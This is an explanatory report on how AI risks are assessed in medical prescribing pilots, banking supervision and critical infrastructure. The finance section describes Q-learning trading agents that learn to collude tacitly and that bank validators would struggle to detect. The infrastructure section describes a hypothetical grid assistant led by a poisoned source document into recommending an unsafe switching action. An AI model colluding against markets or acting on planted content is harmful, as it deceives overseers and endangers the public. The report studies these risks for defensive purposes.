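Utah's earlier pilot, in which a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, has been more contentious. In an April 2026 letter, the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) records that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. After about three months, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But a practitioner still had to authorise every request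 at that point, so this is little evidence of how the AI would perform without that check.

### What 100 or 500 patients can show

Suppose that *n* patients use the acne service and none suffers serious harm. If the true rate of serious harm is *r* and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence:

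*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

| Patients, none seriously harmed | Highest rate still compatible | Chance of seeing at least one case if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 10% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

The absence of serious injuries among the pilot's 500 patients is still consistent with a rate as high as about 0.6%, which would mean 600 serious injuries if 100,000 people used the service. The real rate is probably far lower, because doctors have prescribed these treatments for decades and know their side effects. But the pilot adds little evidence about rare events, such as the AI mistaking a dangerous skin condition for acne.

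The early stages are much better at finding common faults. If one prescription in 20 is faulty, the chance that the first 100 include at least one faulty prescription is over 99%, though the two physicians still have to notice the fault.

The 95% agreement target is also less precise than it looks. If the AI and the physicians agree in 95 of the first 100 cases, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. Agreement also can't reveal a mistake that the AI and the physicians both make, such as trusting a photograph that doesn't show the problem.

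Averages over all patients can hide problems in a small group. If 50 of the 500 patients have very dark skin and none of them is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm in that group could still be as high as 5.8%. Utah has already changed the Doctronic pilot in a way that addresses a similar problem, whether or not that was the reason. Doctronic could originally move to the next phase after 250 prescriptions in total, which is few for a list that may include 200 medicines. It now needs 250 in each group of medicines. Even if none of those 250 led to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%.

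How long patients have been treated matters as well as how many there are. A patient who joins in the last week of the second stage has barely started the treatment when the state decides whether to move to the next stage, so side effects that are slow to appear won't be in the data.

In the third stage, a physician reviews a tenth of the prescriptions. If *k* of a month's prescriptions are bad and the sample is random, the chance of catching at least one is about 1 − 0.9ᵏ. That chance is 10% with one bad prescription, 65% with ten, and 95% with 29. The physician also reviews every reported side effect, which should catch many of the harms that patients notice. The sample is the main protection against harms that patients don't notice, and it is weak unless the fault is widespread. A major update to the AI would also weaken all the earlier evidence.

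### The risk of going without care

A rate of serious harm can't settle whether a service should exist, because patients who don't use it face risks of their own. Some would have seen a doctor, who also makes mistakes, and others would have gone without care. Let *s* be the share of the AI's users who would otherwise have gone without. The AI service reduces serious harm overall if

*h*(AI) < *s* × *h*(no care) + (1 − *s*) × *h*(doctor),

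where each *h* is the rate of serious harm for that option. With invented rates of 0.5% for the AI, 2% for no care and 0.2% for a doctor, the break-even value of *s* is one sixth. If a quarter of the users had no realistic way to see a doctor, the AI would prevent more harm than it caused, although it is more dangerous than a doctor. If nearly all of them would have seen a doctor anyway, it would do net damage.

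For acne, *h*(no care) is low. Untreated acne can leave scars and cause distress, but it is rarely dangerous, so even a small rate of serious harm from the AI would be hard to justify on safety grounds. The case for the service is mostly convenience and money, because it starts at $4.99 a month and patients in the United States wait weeks to months for a dermatologist, according to Dermatology Times. By contrast, a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets may have a stroke, so a prescription renewal service could make more serious mistakes than an acne service and still be worth having.

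Utah's office says its rule is to be less willing to test a use the more harm a wrong answer would do and the harder that harm is to undo. This is sensible for a first trial, when nobody knows how often the AI will be wrong. As a permanent rule, it would ignore the harm from getting no answer, which is often also great for illnesses where a wrong answer does great harm.

The state does not yet have the figures for that other half. Its update on the Doctronic pilot reports anecdotes about round-the-clock access and help in several languages, but no robust evidence of benefit. Nolla could easily estimate *s* by asking each new patient what they would have done without the app, although some would guess wrong. A comparison group would be better. Penda had one, so Korom and colleagues could show that its clinicians made fewer mistakes with the tool than without it. Utah could get one by offering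 the app to a random half of the people on a dermatologist's waiting list.

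## Risk assessment of general AI in finance

Financial firms and their supervisors assess AI at two levels. Banks practise model risk management, in which staff who did not build a model check its design, data and results. Central banks and other supervisors watch the whole financial system for dangers such as bank runs, fire sales (forced selling that drives prices down) and dependence on a few suppliers. A bank's own checks can't rule out these dangers, because models that each work as intended can do damage when they all react the same way.

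### Model risk management inside a bank

For 15 years, the main US text on model risk was SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, issued in April 2011. Fintech companies, insurers and asset managers copied it too, according to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website. The guidance covered methods that turn data into quantitative estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default.

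1. The bank keeps a list of its models, with the purpose and limits of each.
2. The developers write down the theory, data and tests behind a model.
3. Validators who had no part in building the model check whether its design makes sense for that purpose and whether the data are suitable.
4. Once the model is in use, the bank monitors whether the inputs are still correct, whether its customers have changed and how often staff override the results.
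5. The validators compare the model's predictions with what actually happened.
6. The board and senior managers set the rules, and internal auditors check that people follow them.

SR 11-7 called the validators' job "effective challenge". Validators need to have the expertise to find a model's faults, no stake in its approval, and enough influence to get it changed.

The fifth step works well for a credit model. Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, so the bank expects 200 defaults. If defaults are independent, the standard deviation is

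√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14,

and anything from about 172 to 228 defaults would be unremarkable. If 260 people default, the validators know that something is wrong with the model or that the world has changed. (In a recession defaults are not independent, so the normal range is much wider.)

A chatbot is harder to validate than a credit model. If the bank bought the chatbot's model from a supplier, its validators can't examine much of the design. They also have no loan defaults to count, so someone has to read the answers and decide which are wrong. If an update doubles the error rate from one answer in 200 to one in 100, validators who grade 400 answers should expect four errors instead of two, a difference that could easily be luck. If they grade 10,000, they should expect 100 errors instead of 50, which is clear enough, but the grading takes 167 hours at a minute per answer.

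### The 2026 guidance leaves out generative AI

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) summarises the new guidance, which keeps most of the old structure, including validation, monitoring and the comparison of predictions with outcomes. The guidance also discusses models from outside suppliers. It excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but still covers older kinds of machine learning, such as a typical credit-scoring model.

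The new text is also less strict. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still criticise a bank when its weak risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law, as KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) points out.

Banks still have to control the AI that the guidance leaves out. According to a footnote quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a bank's own risk management should determine the controls on tools outside the guidance's scope. The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the agencies left generative AI out because it changes too fast for any fixed framework. This explanation is reasonable, but the omission leaves banks with the least official guidance on their newest and least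 familiar models.

The OCC (2026) has since filled part of the gap with a framework for its examiners. The OCC now calls AI "Super Intelligence", in line with an October executive order, but the term covers everything US law previously called artificial intelligence. The framework has six pillars: what the AI is allowed to do, how bad a failure would be, what controls exist, who is accountable, how the bank would recover, and what evidence shows that the controls work.

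Under the OCC's framework, examiners may classify an AI system by its possible consequences, its authority and how much human oversight it has, rather than by its sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This approach is similar to the two scales that the FDA is considering for medical devices. However, the framework is a set of considerations for examiners, and most of its controls are illustrative.

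Other US authorities want to go further. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners to use when inspecting AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

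Britain has no such exemption for generative AI. Bank of England deputy governor Breeden explained in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that the Bank's 2023 model risk principles apply whatever the technology and deliberately include factors relevant to AI. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, proposed 12 sound practices in June. They include board oversight, risk assessment, model selection, data governance and human oversight, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). A bank could follow all 12 without knowing how its competitors' AI will behave in a crisis.

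### What a bank's own checks can't reveal

Suppose ten funds each have an AI agent that sells £1 billion of bonds when the price falls by 5%, and every £1 billion of sales lowers the price by another 0.5 percentage points. Each fund tests its agent alone and finds that the price ends up 5.5% down, a loss it can accept. But in an actual 5% fall, all ten agents sell and the price ends up 10% down. If other investors have agents that sell at 10%, the price keeps falling. Each fund tested its own agent correctly, but the tests missed the larger fall because nobody tested the agents together.

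The danger of a bank run also depends on its speed. A bank that can quickly raise enough cash to repay 20% of its deposits has four days to find help if customers withdraw 5% of the original total each day. It has four hours if the customers' AI agents move 5% an hour to a bank with better rates.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the whole UK financial system, warned in November 2026 that autonomous AI could speed up movements of deposits and investments, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee considers the use of such agents in systemically important functions still limited. The Bank's survey supports this. The 80% of firms that use AI agents mostly keep a person in charge of the decision:

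| What the firm's AI agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

The 22% is more worrying than the 2% because it could grow quickly without any firm making a dramatic decision. A firm might simply raise the amount an agent can spend without approval.

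Payments raise a different problem. AI systems are probabilistic, while payment systems usually need predictable outcomes, according to an International Monetary Fund (IMF) analysis cited in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026). An AI agent may respond differently to the same request, but a bank has to be able to say whether a payment went through and who authorised it.

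An authority that collects every bank's answers can also tell whether they all rely on the same supplier, while each bank knows only its own. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, outside suppliers already provided a third of AI uses. The UK Treasury can designate a supplier as critical, which puts it under the direct oversight of the financial regulators. Parliament's Treasury Committee wanted the major AI and cloud providers designated by the end of 2026. In April, Breeden confirmed that the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers.

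### How a stress test works

In a stress test, supervisors invent a severe but plausible event and financial firms work out how they would cope. The traditional version measures capital. Suppose a bank has £10 billion of capital and £100 billion of risk-adjusted assets, so its capital ratio is 10%. If the scenario causes £4 billion of losses, the ratio falls to about 6%. If the supervisor requires 7%, the bank needs more capital or less risk.

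A system-wide exercise adds the firms' reactions. Firms report what they would do, such as selling bonds or cutting lending, and the supervisor adds up their answers. If these reactions would make conditions worse, the firms respond to the worse conditions in another round. An exercise like this could find the problem with the ten funds. An operational stress test instead examines services, for example how quickly a bank could restore payments after a cyberattack.

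In January 2026 the Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) of a "wait and see" approach and urged them to run AI-specific stress tests, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026). Breeden rejected the accusation but agreed that stress tests are valuable for understanding AI. By the end of November the Bank had plans for such tests, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) and Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

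| UK exercise | What it tests | Part played by AI | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-wide scenario for private markets | Credit to the economy in a severe downturn | AI companies lose value and AI development slows | Ends in 2027 |
| Exercise for financial authorities | Coordination during several incidents at once | The incidents involve frontier AI | December 2026 |
| Cyber and operational stress test | How firms respond and restore services | One scenario involves frontier AI | 2027 |
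| Next system-wide scenario | Undecided | AI turmoil is one option | Undecided |

None of the confirmed exercises is designed mainly to test how AI traders would behave in a crash. The private markets scenario covers a fall in the value of AI companies, which could hurt even a bank that uses no AI. The other two cover attacks and disruption. No supervisor elsewhere appears to have tested AI trading behaviour.

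Such a test would be hard to run in the usual way. A human trader can tell the supervisor what she would do if bond prices fell by 10%, though she may be wrong. A bank that lets an AI agent decide may not know what the agent would do, so it would have to run the agent through the scenario and watch. Researchers have begun to do something similar in simulated markets.

### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

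Herding means copying other investors instead of acting on one's own information. The economists Cipriani and Guarino published a laboratory test of it in 2009. Each trader sees earlier trades and a private clue about an asset's value, white for high or blue for low, then buys, sells or does nothing. A trader who gets a blue clue but buys because everyone else is buying has herded.

Researchers have since repeated this test with 32 AI agents, in four sessions of eight for each version of the experiment. Each agent's decision was the average response of four language models: Llama 3, Nova Pro and two versions of Claude. The agents made more rational decisions than people had, and relied mostly on their own clues. On this evidence, AI advice might produce fewer bubbles.

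But the agents did herd when the researchers guided them to maximise profit in a version where herding is profitable. In this version, traders know there is a 95% chance that each earlier trade came from an informed trader, while the market maker, who sets the price, puts the chance at only 14%. The price therefore reacts too slowly to earlier trades, and a trader can gain by following them. Investment firms want profit, so this result may predict the behaviour of their AI agents better than the other results do. Averaging the results of the four models also hides differences between them, and a real firm would probably deploy just one.

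*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) adapts another classic experiment, in which people often bid an asset far above its value before the price crashes. Language models did not reliably produce these large bubbles. Their trading strategies also varied less than people's, which could be a weakness in a crisis. A panic ends when someone disagrees with the crowd and starts to buy, and a market of similar traders may have too few such buyers.

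The instructions matter as well as the model. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, built a simulated stock market with dividends and a realistic order book, and gave the AI traders different strategies, information and amounts of money. The traders consistently followed their assigned strategies. This consistency helps firms control their agents, and it suggests that firms could keep a market varied by giving their agents different instructions. However, firms that give their agents similar instructions may get similar trades.

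Results for language models may not apply to other kinds of AI. *Ex Machina*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compares language models with agents that use Q-learning, an older method of learning by trial and error. The comparison uses coordination games, where the best choice depends on what others do. In a bank run, for example, it makes sense to withdraw money if everyone else is about to. The paper concludes that the type of AI is one of the main factors in financial stability.

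### Traders that learn to collude

Q-learning has also raised concerns about collusion. A Q-learning trader keeps a table with an estimate, *Q*, of the long-run profit from each action in each market situation. After every trade it updates the estimate:

new *Q* = (1 − *α*) × old *Q* + *α* × (profit now + *δ* × best *Q* in the next situation).

Here *α* is the speed of learning and *δ* is the weight on future profit. With *α* = 0.1, *δ* = 0.9, an old estimate of 100, a profit of 12 and a best next estimate of 100, the new estimate is 90 + 0.1 × (12 + 90) = 100.2. The trader usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random in case it is better.

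This formula has no term for competitors, yet such agents can learn to avoid competing with each other. In a 2020 study of simulated sellers, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello found that Q-learning programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. If one cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both later returned to high prices.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji found something similar among simulated traders with private information about an asset. Traders who compete hard on such information quickly move the price, which destroys their own profits. The Q-learning traders learned to hold back. Sometimes they did so because of a threat, since a suspicious price movement set off a period of aggressive trading. In noisier markets there was no such threat, but the traders had lost money on a few aggressive trades through bad luck and wrongly learned to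 avoid trading aggressively.

The threat works if future profits matter enough. Suppose that each of two traders earns 10 per round when both hold back and 6 when both compete, and that one who breaks ranks earns 16 once, after which both compete forever. Holding back is worthwhile if

10 ÷ (1 − *δ*) ≥ 16 + 6*δ* ÷ (1 − *δ*),

which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 0.6. When trades are seconds apart, a profit in the next round is worth almost as much as one now, so *δ* is close to 1 and the condition is easy to meet.

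A bank's validators would struggle to notice this collusion. They would see an agent that makes steady profits within its limits and has never exchanged a message with a rival. If they tested it against simulated rivals that don't learn, the collusion might not appear at all. But the evidence for such collusion comes from simplified markets that stay the same for a very large number of rounds, which gives the agents far more practice than a changing market would. It shows that collusion without communication is possible but gives little indication of how common it is.

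### What a simulated market can't show

The paper on the bubble experiment ends with a warning about relying on markets made up only of language models to reproduce human behaviour. Real markets mix people, language models and older trading programs, and a crash may depend on how they affect each other. Firms also add their own data, instructions and trading limits to the models, and keep these secret. The models in the herding experiment are several generations old, and their training data may have included descriptions of the original experiment.

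A simulation can't give the probability of a real crash either. If a simulated market crashes in 30 of 100 runs, the 30% partly reflects how many traders the researchers included and how much they let each one borrow. Simulations are more useful for comparisons, such as how often the market crashes with and without a pause in trading when everything else stays the same.

In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are attempting such comparisons by putting language models in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. According to the BIS summary, they will compare the models with simple rule-based traders, look for causes of correlated behaviour, and test interventions. The project was still under way at its last update in June.

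### Models that can find flaws in banks' software

Supervisors reacted faster to the cyber risk from general AI than to its effects on trading, because evidence of the danger appeared suddenly in 2026. The Bank of England's July report describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the strongest models carried out multi-stage attacks with little human help. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed one difficult software analysis test in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, compared with about 12 hours for a human expert. These tests had no active defenders, so they do not show that a model could break into a well-protected bank, though stronger models have appeared since.

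The same ability helps defenders. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its usual number. By 22 May, Anthropic had used Claude Mythos Preview to find 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software, but had reported only 1,596 of them to the software's maintainers. Checking and reporting flaws therefore now seems to take much longer than finding them.

A bank faces the same bottleneck. Its backlog of unfixed flaws grows each month by the number found minus the number fixed. Suppose it can fix 100 a month and AI raises the number found from 80 to 200. After a year it has 1,200 known flaws that an attacker could use. It could double its capacity and fix all 200, but every fix changes a working system. If one fix in 200 causes an outage, the bank would be safer from attackers, but its customers would face one outage a month instead of 0.4.

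The Financial Policy Committee considered three scenarios built on this problem. In the best one, defenders keep the backlog roughly stable and the main burden is constant repair work. In another, large firms cope, but an attack or shutdown at a shared supplier disrupts many of them at once, a danger the IMF has also emphasised. In the worst, the backlog rises sharply and attackers hit several firms and suppliers through the same flaws. The committee gave no probabilities, so firms can use the scenarios to prepare but not to work out how much to spend.

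In May, the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury told firms to make sure their boards understand these risks, to fix flaws faster, to keep track of suppliers' software and to prepare for recovery. In July, the Bank set up a forum where regulators, the National Cyber Security Centre and financial firms with access to advanced models share information. It is also updating the tests in which security specialists imitate real attackers. In the Bank's latest research with the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected the cyber abilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

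These measures mostly strengthen existing rules. New draft guidance on cyber risk, open for comment until February 2027, adds no requirements either. This lets firms act quickly, but smaller ones may lack the staff. Restricting the strongest models to trusted users gives firms some time, though perhaps not much. The July report cites evidence that models anyone can download and run are only four to eight months behind. The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes further progress in such models and recent incidents that show how hard AI agents are to control.

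The Daily Record (2026) reports that US regulators have also questioned banks about systems such as Mythos. But the agencies have recently made it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism of a bank. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants the agencies to reverse these limits, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks.

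### Is finance better prepared than other sectors?

There is a good case that finance is better prepared than other sectors to assess the risks of general AI. Large banks already have lists of models, independent validators and examiners who check their work. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need to make sure AI operates safely. Finance also has authorities that look for failures across the whole system and have run stress tests for years. A hospital that wants to assess a chatbot may have to create the procedure first. Firms have also been cautious, and few allow their AI agents broad autonomy.

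But much of this preparation is for a different kind of model. Validators are used to comparing a model's numerical output with an outcome, but a general-purpose model produces text and actions, and somebody has to find the errors in them. In the United States, the guidance built on validators' experience now excludes such models, which leaves bankers to settle many questions about agentic AI, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. Few firms understand the models they buy in much depth, and federal AI documents seldom mention finance. Hedgeweek reports that Breeden has suggested agentic AI may need its own rules because continuous human oversight will become harder to maintain.

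System-wide risks are a more serious objection. The FCA's *The Mills Review* argues that as firms and customers delegate more to AI, the danger shifts from harm within one firm towards harm across the system. Similarly, before the 2008 crisis, many banks measured their risks with elaborate models that did not capture what would happen when everyone tried to sell similar assets at once.

Finance is probably ahead of healthcare at finding ordinary errors, at least in banks large enough to employ validators. It also has better tools for studying collective failures, but it has barely begun to use them on AI. A supervisor could start with firms whose agents already act with conditional autonomy. It could give them all the same hypothetical market crash, have them run their actual agents through it, and add up the resulting trades.

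## Risk assessment of general AI in electricity, water and transport

Electricity, water and transport companies depend on operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and move physical equipment such as valves, circuit breakers and railway points. An AI error that reaches this equipment can injure people directly, for example by making drinking water unsafe. Such harm is harder to undo than a wrong payment, which a bank can often reverse. The US government has tried to assess these risks one sector at a time, but the agencies involved did little more than list them.

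### Seconds to act and few chances to test

A power grid has to balance supply and demand from moment to moment. When a large power station fails, the grid's frequency starts to fall at a rate of

rate = lost power × normal frequency ÷ (2 × energy stored in spinning generators).

Suppose a 50-hertz grid with 120 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy loses 1.5 gigawatts of supply. The frequency falls by 1.5 × 50 ÷ 240, or about 0.3 hertz a second. If automatic switches start to disconnect customers at 48.8 hertz, they will do so in just under four seconds unless something else reacts first. Batteries and power stations react automatically, but an engineer could not read a chatbot's advice in that time, let alone judge it. The final chain of disconnections in the blackout that hit mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 took about half a minute. AI had no known part in that blackout.

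Other tasks leave much more time to correct a mistake. A wrong chlorine dose may take hours to reach the first tap, so staff can correct it if they notice. Railway planners have days to check a timetable, while a driverless train may have to brake at once. The time available therefore depends on the task as well as the sector, and an assessment of "AI in transport" that ignores these differences will be of little use.

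Testing is the other difficulty, because much of the equipment is old and the operator can't switch off a city's water to try out new software. Suppose engineers want to show that an AI makes fewer than one unsafe recommendation per 1,000 hours. They would need about 3,000 hours without one, by the rule of thumb used for the Utah pilot. If they can test on the live plant for only 16 hours a year, this would take almost 190 years.

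They could instead let the AI watch the plant's data and make recommendations that nobody follows, which would give them 3,000 hours of observation in about four months. This is a good way to estimate the error rate, but it can't show whether tired operators would catch the errors, and the four months may not include a flood or a heatwave.

### How close general-purpose AI gets to the machinery

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) provides some evidence on where companies use AI. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this guidance with eight partner agencies from seven countries, including the United States. The guidance uses a common model that divides an industrial network into levels, from the equipment up to the office.

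| Level | In a water plant, for example | Typical AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Sensors, pumps and the small computers that control them | Simple predictive models that spot unusual readings |
| 2–3 | Control room screens and site-wide records | Predictive models that warn of failing equipment or advise operators |
| 4–5 | Office networks | Language models and AI agents that help with paperwork and analysis |

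According to CISA, most of the AI used near the machinery consists of narrow predictive models, while language models are typically used in the office. This is reassuring, but the description is general and gives no counts of companies or systems. This separation may also weaken without anyone deciding to end it, because suppliers increasingly build AI into industrial devices and a utility can acquire it when replacing a worn-out part. Some of these devices need an internet connection to work.

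A language model in the office can also affect a valve it isn't connected to, if an engineer asks the model for advice and then turns the valve.

### Seventeen assessments in 90 days

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. It required the federal agencies responsible for critical infrastructure to assess the risks of AI in their sectors within 90 days, and every year after that. Nine agencies had to cover 16 sectors, including energy, water and transport. They submitted 17 assessments on time, one for each sector and one for a subsector.

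The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, then checked all 17 assessments for its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It used federal guidance to identify six activities that any such assessment should include.

| Activity | Assessments that fully did it | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 of 17 | Two left out details, such as their sources |
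| Identify uses of AI | 17 | Nothing |
| Identify potential risks | 0 | Only one estimated likelihood |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | None had a measure that combined likelihood and impact |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 | One had none |
| Match these to the risks | 0 | Seven did so in part, ten not at all |

The agencies did the equivalent of describing the clinic's chatbot and listing hazards and safeguards without working out how often a dangerous reply would get past the nurse. Because they had not estimated the level of risk, they had no basis for deciding which hazards to deal with first. GAO also considers this one reason they failed to match safeguards to risks. One assessment, for example, discussed attacks that use AI and listed ways to reduce risk, but did not connect the two.

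The agencies gave three main reasons. They said 90 days was too short. Most also said that uses of AI were changing quickly and that they lacked data on the uses and the risks. Finally, most had followed a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) template that did not cover likelihood, the level of risk or which safeguards addressed which risks.

The template is probably the best explanation for the pattern, because the agencies mostly covered only what it required. Lack of time can't explain why nearly all of them left out the same things. But even with a better template, the agencies would still have lacked the missing data, and one that had to fill in a box marked "likelihood" might just have guessed.

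A single likelihood for a whole sector may also mean little. The United States has tens of thousands of water systems, ranging from big-city networks to wells that serve a few dozen homes. An agency could avoid this problem by assessing typical uses. Suppose an AI recommends a chlorine dose every hour, between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 recommendations is dangerous, and staff catch 99% of the dangerous ones. With 8,760 recommendations a year, an average of 0.009 to 0.09 dangerous doses would get through at each plant annually.

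The manager of one plant would expect such an error once in 11 to 114 years and might reasonably worry about other things. But if 1,000 plants use the same kind of system, the agency should expect 9 to 88 dangerous doses a year. Even from this rough range, the agency could see that the problem deserves attention, which no single plant could learn from its own records.

GAO checked only whether each element was present, not whether the analysis was good. The order also covered all kinds of AI, so the results provide little information about general-purpose models in particular. The auditors did not reveal which sectors did well or badly because the assessments may contain sensitive information, so a water company can't find out whether its own sector's assessment was the one that estimated likelihood.

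A few details of the assessments are public. The assessments list more than 150 beneficial uses of AI. The agencies reported that their sectors had adopted AI mainly for work that was already partly automated, and that more complex uses were still to come.

### What became of the order

The process improved at first. In August 2024 CISA, which is part of DHS, issued a new template that asked agencies to match safeguards to uses of AI and to express risks as percentages or rankings. According to GAO, the template and a broader DHS framework from November 2024 still did not fully cover likelihood. GAO recommended that DHS quickly close the remaining gaps, and DHS agreed to do so by 31 March 2025.

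President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, days before the second round of assessments was due. In March another order began a review of federal infrastructure policy, and DHS paused its work under the 2024 presidential memorandum on how agencies should manage infrastructure risks. In February 2026 GAO still listed its recommendation as open, with completion expected on 31 March 2027, two years later than DHS had first promised. The date had not changed by July, and DHS planned no new sector assessments until the review was over.

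A 2021 law still gives the agencies a reason to look at AI, because it requires them to assess risks to their sectors. It does not single out AI, though, so an agency could comply without saying much about it.

The organisations that would run a new round are also changing. In July 2026 DHS proposed a new framework for infrastructure security, after the administration eliminated the previous one in 2025 (Geller, 2026, *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*). CISA is rebuilding after staffing cuts and has given itself a year to review its services (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). GAO's *DHS Priority Recommendations* reports that CISA has not told the sector agencies how to work with others on risks to operational technology.

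### A grid operator's assistant gives bad advice

Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, have studied how a problem with general-purpose AI could spread through infrastructure. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) divide the risk into five parts and illustrate them with a hypothetical incident on an electricity grid.

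A company that runs transmission lines buys an AI assistant to help with faults, maintenance and operating decisions. The assistant searches manuals, fault reports, notes on the grid's layout and notices from suppliers. An attacker tampers with one of these sources. Later, when the grid is under strain, the assistant recommends a switching action that looks normal but is unsafe. The operator is short of time and has already dealt with many alarms, so she accepts it.

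| Part of the framework | Question | In the grid example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | What can attackers and defenders newly do with AI? | The attacker uses AI to tailor the false information |
| Infiltration pathways | How does the problem get in? | Through a document that the assistant searches |
| Cross-system propagation | How does it spread? | Other tools reuse the false information, and neighbouring parts of the grid come under more stress |
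| Control authority | Who is really in control? | The operator has the final say but no time to check |
| Response capacity | Can the organisation cope? | The company and its supplier are unsure who should fix the assistant, and have no plan for doing so |

An analyst who sorts risks by type of attack might label this case "data poisoning" and recommend better protection for the documents. That would help, but Thapa and colleagues point out that the label does not explain why one bad document could disturb a grid. If the company considers all five parts, it might also stop other tools from reusing the assistant's output, or require a second source for any switching action.

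The framework pays more attention to attacks than to ordinary mistakes, because Thapa and colleagues include safety failures only when they overlap with security. But in the grid example, the assistant could give the same bad advice without an attacker if someone forgot to remove an old manual, and the operator could accept it for the same reasons. An infrastructure company should probably start with this accidental case, because out-of-date manuals are more common than attackers who understand its grid.

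Evidence for the five parts is very uneven. Thapa and colleagues screened 250 sources and kept 226. Of the sources they kept, 157 dealt with new capabilities and only 23 with failures that spread between systems, although such failures could do the most damage. A source could count towards several parts. The researchers warn that these counts reflect what people have written about, not how often anything happens, and they give no probabilities.

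### Why faster detection may not help

One of the most useful ideas in *SoK* is to measure how long it takes to contain a problem. AI security research usually measures how accurately or quickly a detector works. An operator needs to know whether

time to detect + time to check + time to decide + time to act < time until harm.

Suppose that software takes one minute to detect a fault in the assistant's advice. An engineer then takes five minutes to check the alarm, a manager takes ten to approve a response, and a crew takes four to carry it out. If harm would follow in 15 minutes, this 20-minute process is too slow. Even if the software detected the fault in one second, the company would still be more than four minutes late. Letting the engineer act without waiting for the manager would cut the total to 10 minutes. If harm would follow in four seconds, people could not respond in time, and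 the company would have to rely on automatic protection.

Thapa and colleagues found a similar mismatch in other areas. Researchers often assume that they can inspect a model, retrain it and test it offline. But the operator may have a sealed product from a supplier, connected to decades-old equipment that runs day and night. A defence that needs full access to the model may therefore be unusable, even if it works well in a laboratory.

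Staff may also use chatbots that the company hasn't approved, for instance to troubleshoot a pump or write code. Thapa and colleagues call this shadow AI. Analysts can't assess the risks of a system they don't know about.

### Have there been any accidents?

There appears to be no public record of a general-purpose AI causing a blackout, contaminating a water supply or crashing a train while a company was using it to run its operations. The nearest examples involve other kinds of software. In August 2003, the alarm system in an Ohio utility's control room failed without warning, so the operators did not realise how serious the problems on their lines were. About 50 million people lost power. Like the operator in the grid example, they relied on a system that had stopped giving them the right information.

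In October 2023 a driverless taxi operated by Cruise hit a woman in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The taxi's software misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, which is partly why such a fault is hard to find in advance. The software was narrow AI built for one job, and a general-purpose model that advised on many jobs would have many more opportunities to apply a good rule in the wrong situation.

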